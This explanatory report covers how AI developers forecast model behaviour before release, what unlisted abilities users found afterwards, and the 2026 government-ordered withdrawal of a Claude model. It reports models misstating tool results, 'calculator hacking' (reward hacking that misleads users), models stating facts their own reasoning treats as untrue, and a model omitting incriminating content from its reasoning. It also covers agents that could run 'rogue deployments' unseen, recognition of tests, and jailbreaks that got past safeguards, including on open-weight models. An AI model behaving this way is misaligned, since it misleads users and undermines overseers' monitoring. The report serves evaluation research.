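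Access has improved for at least one group. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study, published the same year, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Testing only models that are about to go on sale could have missed this risk. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, has argued that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators now want outside testing to begin during training.

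## Replaying real conversations to predict behaviour after release

Most tests of a new model check for a danger that someone has already named, so they cannot find problems outside the testers' own list. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that starts from real conversations instead. Testers give the new model old user conversations and examine its replies, including for problems that nobody has listed.

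### How a replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, with users' identities removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search of the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
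4. Add any new kinds to the list, then measure how often each kind on the list occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it does not show how a user would have responded. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so. Another OpenAI model graded the replies.

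### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer first wants to know whether a problem will become more or less common. For nine of the eleven kinds of harmful content, Williams and colleagues could compare the replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Across three launches, the real rates of these nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7. When the other categories were included, the replay's accuracy was 84%. The replay was less accurate for small changes, and it got 20 of 27 right when every change in the nine kinds was counted.

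Thirteen cases is a small sample, and six of them involve extremism or hate. Still, the replay did clearly better than the difficult prompts, which OpenAI had been using in its launch decisions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of exact rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a problem occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15. Some errors were far larger, as these results for GPT-5.4 show.

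| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row is the method's best result, because the rate tripled and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. In the last row, the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

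They also compared the replay with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the replay did better in 8 of those. Forecasts are most valuable for such categories, but a developer cannot know before release which ones they will be.

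The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a fair test, but they did not inform the model's release. OpenAI recorded one set before the launch in March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and recorded another in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The published results use the April set.

To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The user requests were unchanged, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. This simulation error accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspected that the replay had generated its replies with different software from the live product, and has since fixed this.

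Replays also reduce the problem of models recognising tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.1% of replays, 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests as tests.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a new habit that OpenAI had not been tracking. It used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing what its developers intended. The habit misleads users about how the model got its answer, although this does little harm when the answer is only a sum.

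Williams and colleagues found that their automated search "would have surfaced" the habit before GPT-5.1's release. They ran this experiment afterwards, so OpenAI did not catch the problem in time. The habit was also fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. The result is encouraging, but it is little help in estimating how many less common problems the search would miss.

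Replaying real conversations does weaken the first premise of the argument against testing, because no tester had to think of calculator hacking in advance. The old conversations did not have to contain it either. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often in the replays as it had with real users, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

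Outside testers could therefore use the method without a company's private data if they had access to the model, but their forecasts would be less accurate. In the main study, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for the six categories most closely tied to tool use, which is largely absent from WildChat.

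Even OpenAI has difficulty replaying conversations that involve tools. A coding agent may edit files or send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original record, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. Another model was then used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It identified the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

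### One in a million messages

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The chance that a test misses a behaviour entirely is (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of messages that show the behaviour and n is the number of messages tested.

The table applies this to a test of 200,000 messages and a service that handles 100 million messages a day.

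| How often the behaviour occurs | Expected cases in the test | Chance that the test misses it | Cases per day after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 messages | 20 | Almost zero | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | 82% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 98% | 10 |

The test will probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages, which will then occur about 100 times a day after release. The developer would need to replay about 3 million messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

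Finding a new kind of behaviour takes more than one example, because it means recognising what several odd replies have in common. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. On that assumption, they could be 95% confident that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average and rarely fewer than ten.

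### Extrapolating from the worst results

A year earlier, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, had tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they measured the probability that a query would produce the bad behaviour, whereas testers usually record only whether it did. A model may refuse a query every time a tester tries it and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering.

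Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues assumed that the highest probability p among n queries follows

−log p = K × n^(−c),

where K and c are positive numbers. The formula has the same shape as the one OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's coding score, with the number of queries in place of compute. They estimated K and c from the ten most dangerous queries in a small test. The tenth most dangerous of 1,000 queries, for example, indicates what to expect from the worst of 100.

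Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, and the formula implies it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

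To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They calculated how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

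A tenfold error is much larger than OpenAI's median error of 1.5 times, but Jones and colleagues had a harder prediction to make, because OpenAI could count most of the behaviours it was predicting directly in the replayed conversations.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, though they expected the method to work over larger ones. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. The method can measure the probability of a bad behaviour only if testers have already defined it, so it cannot discover one they did not list.

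Later work tries to measure rare behaviour with less computation. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a small model with a version that had less safety training and produces harmful replies more often. This let them estimate the original model's rate of harmful replies from about a thirtieth as many samples. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searched artificial prompts for ones that produced ever more extreme replies, tracking how unlikely such prompts were. They cautioned that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use, because real users do not write prompts that way.

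### Common habits and severe abilities

Replays measure what a model tends to do when ordinary users talk to it. They work well for problems like invented tool results, where the total harm depends largely on how many people encounter them. But they are a poor measure of capabilities, because even a million conversations will not show that a model can build a working exploit if nobody asks for one.

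Old conversations are especially unlikely to contain such requests, because people had little reason to ask the previous model for things it could not do. A new model that can do them will attract new users and uses. Williams and colleagues found that users' requests changed little enough between successive GPT-5 models for the forecasts to hold up. They warned against taking this as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do. The jump in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was an expansion of this kind.

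The ChatGPT study also left out the settings where a severe ability would be most likely to appear. It excluded business customers, users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and developers who connect their own software to the models. An attacker with a scaffold would probably be a Codex user or one of these developers. The ChatGPT replay also stopped after one reply, whereas each model in ExploitBench had up to 300 turns to exploit a flaw.

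An average rate can also badly understate the risk from someone trying to cause harm. If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting them. If an attacker finds a prompt that works every time, it doesn't matter how rarely ordinary users send it, and the attacker can share it.

OpenAI describes replays as a complement to adversarial testing, and its launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates why it needs both. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a replay of coding tasks from OpenAI staff, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the drop could reflect weaker detection, since the graders relied on the model's written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in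 it. Even if the whole improvement was real, Astra was still the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

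## Abilities found by users and by developers: old ciphers, game code and internet cryptography

Three discoveries in the autumn of 2026 revealed abilities that testers had not listed, or had listed for a different reason. Users of released models solved centuries-old ciphers and rebuilt the source code of commercial video games. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, using models they had not yet released.

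### Old ciphers

On 31 August, Jaff (2026), of the testing company Vals AI, described in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* how he had asked Anthropic's model to choose an unsolved cipher and solve it. He told it to avoid ciphers that could have many plausible answers and the few that had already defeated thousands of people.

The model settled on a cipher of 64 numbers that Sir Thomas Urquhart published in 1653, and solved it in 44 minutes without further help. The numbers form two lines of 32 and directly follow 32 short passages in Urquhart's book. Each number gives the position of a word in the matching passage, and the first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. The model then used a similar rule to read all but nine letters of a longer Urquhart cipher.

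Jaff had spent months trying to get other leading models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success. But he thought they might have solved this one, because the clue was simple. So it is hard to tell whether Fable 5.1 was much better at ciphers or just better at picking an easy one.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra three days later, on 3 September. Business customers and subscribers to the most expensive plans started getting it the next day (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Carter Church, an AI engineer, then used it to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), the model took six hours to read two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, which gave the positions of French and allied troops. Church said he had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking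 or the period.

He checked the solution with Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo said in mid-October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. These solutions began about two weeks after Astra's release, but some of the code-breakers used Anthropic's models, so Astra was not the only cause.

Human experts could probably have read many of these ciphers already. Church said that traditional methods work but take so long that historians leave such letters unread, and that AI mostly brings "persistence". The main change is that solving a cipher now takes less time and expertise. A tester who checks only whether a model can do something no human can would miss this change, although it can matter just as much when the task is harmful.

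OpenAI does not appear to have published a test of this ability at launch. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on about 40 benchmarks, including one on transcribing sheet music for string quartets, but none on historical ciphers. The company may still have known about the ability, since developers try many things on a new model without publishing the results. Outside specialists had already studied a closely related task. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a case study from June 2026, examined how well GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o could transcribe and decipher encrypted postcards, most of which used simple ciphers.

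The solutions put nobody in danger and gave historians new sources, but they were a loss for the hobbyists. One code-breaker told Tomokiyo "I feel useless," and Tomokiyo himself had "mixed feelings" about seeing such hard problems solved so easily.

### Game code

Decompiling a game means reconstructing readable source code from the finished program. Hobbyists do it to run old games on new machines, modify them, or learn how they work. In matching decompilation, the strictest form, the reconstructed code must compile to exactly the same machine instructions as the original.

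This gives an AI agent a precise target. The agent can write one function, compile it, compare the result with the original and try again. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* describes a hobbyist's tool that runs this loop with Claude, and a trial of it on 60 functions. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes much of the sudden success with old software, from GoldenEye to Photoshop, to the agent having an answer to check its work against.

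The ability had been visible for most of a year. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a hobbyist, Lewis, who had greatly sped up his work on a Nintendo 64 game by switching to Claude Opus 4.5 and a new process. Lewis later reported in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that the share of matching code had risen quickly from about 25% to 58%. After he changed his methods it reached about 75%, then stalled, "this time perhaps for good".

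Heumann (2026) then described a more ambitious project in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*: three months of work with AI agents on a popular first-person shooter. He must have started it before Astra's release. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009, and reports that 83% of the rebuilt game's functions now match the original byte for byte.

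On 15 October, six weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, decomp.dev, a website that tracked the progress of decompilation projects, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It*, quoted the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, as saying that a game of moderate size used to take several active contributors years to decompile. Encounter said recent models such as Astra were much better at following complex directions and writing natural code.

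According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing because AI has* (2026), Encounter objected to people who copied unfinished volunteer projects, completed them with AI and gave little back, rather than to AI itself. Others rushed to publish barely working PC versions of games while volunteers were still reconstructing the code. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* reports that the closure was only partial, since the site switched off its public index but will keep its records of existing projects.

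In this case OpenAI had published a test of a closely related ability. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out the core logic of a program without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

The four-attempt results are more revealing. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. In fact, 31% remained unsolved after four attempts, which suggests that many tasks were beyond its ability. Astra left less than 1% unsolved. Readers of the launch announcement could have seen that a large class of programs had just become much easier to reverse-engineer.

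However, OpenAI presented SRE-Bench as a measure of hacking skill, and decompiling a game is not an attack on a computer network. The list included the ability but apparently not this consequence. OpenAI may have anticipated such uses, but its announcement does not mention them. The benchmark also does not require matching source code, so its results would not have predicted how far hobbyists could get with a whole game.

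Releasing the model harmed people who had no part in that decision. Volunteers lost control of work they had shared freely. Koebler reported that small game developers were regularly finding AI-written copies of their games, and that mostly working imitations of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design software had appeared within a few days. Copyright holders can respond, and someone apparently did in Heumann's case, since he had removed two earlier posts about his project and blamed "corporate America".

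### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

The cryptography that protects online messages and payments relies on mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard to solve in a useful amount of time. If someone finds an easier way to solve one of them, everyone who relies on that problem may have to switch to different cryptography, because fixing a single program is not enough.

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses of this mathematical kind "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, and said that the newer US standards, designed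 to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

This discovery came before release. The companies added that they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before releasing them, and to give defenders time to act. They were therefore already testing for cryptographic ability, even if nobody could have specified these particular weaknesses in advance. As with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill, the testers learned most by giving a model a problem with no known answer.

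The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long the models had the ability before anyone noticed, or how long the government knew before the public did. The statement also leaves open whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, other developers could probably find them soon too, and the companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

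It is also unclear whether models already on sale could have found the weaknesses with enough effort. The companies are strengthening safeguards on both their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. This may just be a precaution. But if a released model also had the ability, the companies discovered it after release, though before an attacker did.

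Keeping the methods secret slows their spread but makes the warning harder to use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US government notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies including the National Security Agency (NSA) found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Bitcoin holders, for example, could not find out whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was affected.

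Switching to the newer standards is the larger burden. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several years moving their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organisations face the same work, many with fewer engineers. They would have had to switch eventually, and an early warning is far better than learning of the weaknesses from an attack.

### What could have exposed the first two before release

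Broad skill tests work when someone has already thought to test for roughly the right skill. SRE-Bench detected the jump in reverse engineering, and a benchmark of solved ciphers would probably have detected the ability to solve old ciphers. But each new benchmark covers only one more skill, and the string-quartet test shows that even a very obscure skill can be tested while a closely related one is missed.

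In open-ended exploration, the tester does not have to choose the exact task. Jaff chose only the subject, and the model picked the puzzle. The experiment was also cheap. Fable 5.1 used about 176,000 tokens to solve the first Urquhart cipher, which would have cost under $9 even if OpenAI had charged its full Astra output rate of $50 per million tokens for all of them. At that price, a developer could try 50 unsolved ciphers for about $440, though harder ones would cost more. Unsolved puzzles also have an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, because their answers cannot have been in the training data.

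Testers would have learned less about games by exploring. Heumann's project used more than 500 billion tokens, ten thousand times the largest budget AISI allowed per attempt in its study of hacking tasks. Even at a tenth of Astra's list price for input, that many tokens would cost $500,000. Testers could instead have tried the model on a sample of functions from several games and estimated how much of a whole game it could rebuild, though Lewis's stall at 75% suggests that the remaining functions may be much harder than the first ones.

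Exploration is also difficult because someone has to think of the subject. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would think to try an old cipher. A group of 50 testers chosen at random would have a 0.05% chance of including such a person, while a service with 10 million users would have about 100 of them. This is why users so often find abilities before testers do, and a few hundred extra testers would barely raise the chance of finding them first.

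Giving specialists early access avoids relying on those odds, because the developer picks people who already have a hard problem to solve. Tomokiyo had a list of unsolved ciphers, and decomp.dev had an index of unfinished games. Either could have served as a test with answers that are easy to check. Specialists would also have noticed the social effects sooner than OpenAI's staff. Encounter could have explained what would happen to volunteer projects once anyone with a subscription could finish them.

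A developer still has to decide which specialists to invite. In all three discoveries, the work had long depended on patient effort and the result was fairly easy to verify. A solved cipher gives readable text, rebuilt code either matches the original or does not, and mathematicians can check an attack on a cryptographic problem. Fields that share both features and have a backlog of unsolved problems are sensible places to look for the next unlisted ability. Abilities that are hard to verify, such as skill at manipulating people, would be harder to find this way.

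None of these methods would necessarily have changed the release of Astra. The ability to read Napoleonic letters is no reason to withhold a model, and the developers themselves made the discovery that, of these three, is closest to a route to catastrophe. That is encouraging, but the comparison partly reflects who publishes what. Users announce their discoveries, whereas a developer may keep quiet about a dangerous ability it finds and cannot report one it misses.

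### Procedures for finding unlisted risks

A developer could commit to searching regularly for unlisted abilities instead of leaving the search to curious staff and customers. None of the 12 companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues reviewed had committed to a process for identifying new areas of risk. Nine scored 0% on this point. The other three, Amazon, NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42, mentioned that testing might reveal new risks, but each scored no more than 10%.

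The gap exists even though methods are available. Stelling and colleagues pointed to published techniques for open-ended testing and to OpenAI's own work on GPT-4o, and suggested that even a regular review of the research literature would be a start. The first version of OpenAI's framework included a "dedicated workstream" for identifying and adding new categories of risk, and acknowledged that the existing categories were almost certainly incomplete. Its later framework dropped this.

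Meta was the only one of the 12 companies to commit to looking for new risks after release and feeding what it found back into its analysis. Without that second step, a company might learn of a new ability from its users and still not test its next model for it.

The review covered Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was replaced in February 2026, so its scores cannot show whether companies' promises have improved. Companies' practices show signs of change. OpenAI's replays of old conversations can reveal unlisted misbehavior such as calculator hacking, but not skills that few users have thought to request. Both companies' tests of cryptographic ability go further, though they extend hacking, a category already on the list. Unless its framework requires such practices, a company can also drop them without breaking any promise.

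A written procedure would need a way to sort newly found abilities, because most will be harmless. OpenAI and Meta already have criteria for deciding which risks to track, including whether the harm is plausible, severe and hard to reverse. Skill with old ciphers clearly would not meet these criteria. Game decompilation probably wouldn't either, although decompilation also helps attackers find flaws in programs whose source code is secret.

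## When discovery after release comes too late: the 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Skill with old ciphers is harmless, but if users discovered a dangerous ability instead, the harm would depend largely on how quickly the developer could withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models three days after releasing them, on the US government's orders. The public evidence points to a weakness in the models' safeguards, and no official has described a newly discovered ability. The case is therefore better evidence about how quickly a model can be withdrawn than about unexpected abilities.

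### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block responses that appear to help with hacking.

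The timeline below draws on Anthropic's dates and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources in the company and the government. Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
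| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a formal export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as recalling a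 product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic shut the model down less than five hours after receiving the directive and about a day after Amazon's call. A company probably can't withdraw a popular model much faster than that, but the shutdown could not undo what users had already done. If someone had used Fable 5 to write a working exploit on 10 June, the exploit would still have worked on 13 June.

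The government could act quickly because it used a private letter to one company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

The legal basis was uncertain, however. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model never receives its weights or source code, and that the bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. If a court accepts it, the government may need the developer's consent, or a new law, to withdraw the next model as quickly.

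### What is publicly known of the reason

The directive cited national security but gave no specific concern. It relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by countries such as Russia and China. Yet Harvard Law Review notes that the directive covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. When the restrictions ended, Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had never explained them.

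Anthropic's explanation centres on Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

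Officials focused more on how Anthropic had behaved. One told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Kessler told Congress that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global reported no details of the evaluation's findings.

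A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected the government was not very alarmed by the model and was continuing its long feud with Anthropic over military use of Claude. The feud was real, but the evidence that it caused the order is circumstantial. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests its concern about hacking went beyond one company.

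Even the government's supporters have not publicly claimed that Amazon discovered an ability Anthropic had missed. Anthropic already knew the model was extremely good at hacking, which is why it had built the safeguards. The surprise resembles the case of the system that answered dangerous questions in Morse code, where the problem was a gap in the model's refusals.

Heavy testing had not closed this gap. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic had warned that narrower ones were probably unavoidable. Testers cannot spend as much time on a model as the public does. If 100 million people each use it for one minute, that adds up to about 1.7 million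 hours.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. To bring Fable 5 back, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

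Anthropic reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the 19 days without Fable 5 may not have made the public much safer, although the government had not published its own assessment of the danger.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

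- It will give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, along with help from its own staff.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Some of this built on work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The company separately opened a public programme for reporting jailbreaks and promised a team to monitor reports around the clock.

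It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the bypass would probably have scored 0.

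Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison is a poor measure of total danger, because the same output will score lower as other models improve, even though more people will be able to use it to cause harm.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could cut off access to Fable 5 because users reached it only through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Developers that publish a model's weights give up this option. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also remove such a model's safeguards by training it further.

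AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that developers lose monitoring, classifiers and account bans when they release a model's weights, because all three require control over access to the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

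GLM-5.3, a stronger model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026, has the same weakness. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI had also found that the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2, let it help build exploits.

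Open models matter here partly because they are only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January. For hacking, estimates range from about four to seven months across sources that include AISI's July study, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

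| Assessment | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated attacks on networks | About 5 months, counting from the release of the weights |

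AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. The assessments do not fully agree, however. Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, while Barry's estimate would place GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before that announcement. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at the other skills in the index.

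The last row shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest simulation. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 from foreigners. In July AISI could not say whether open models would repeat the large jumps closed models had made that spring. By November anyone could download a model that roughly matched Mythos 5 on these simulations.

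Even if Fable 5 had been dangerous, withdrawing it permanently would have given defenders about five extra months. That could still be valuable, but only if they used the time to fix their systems.

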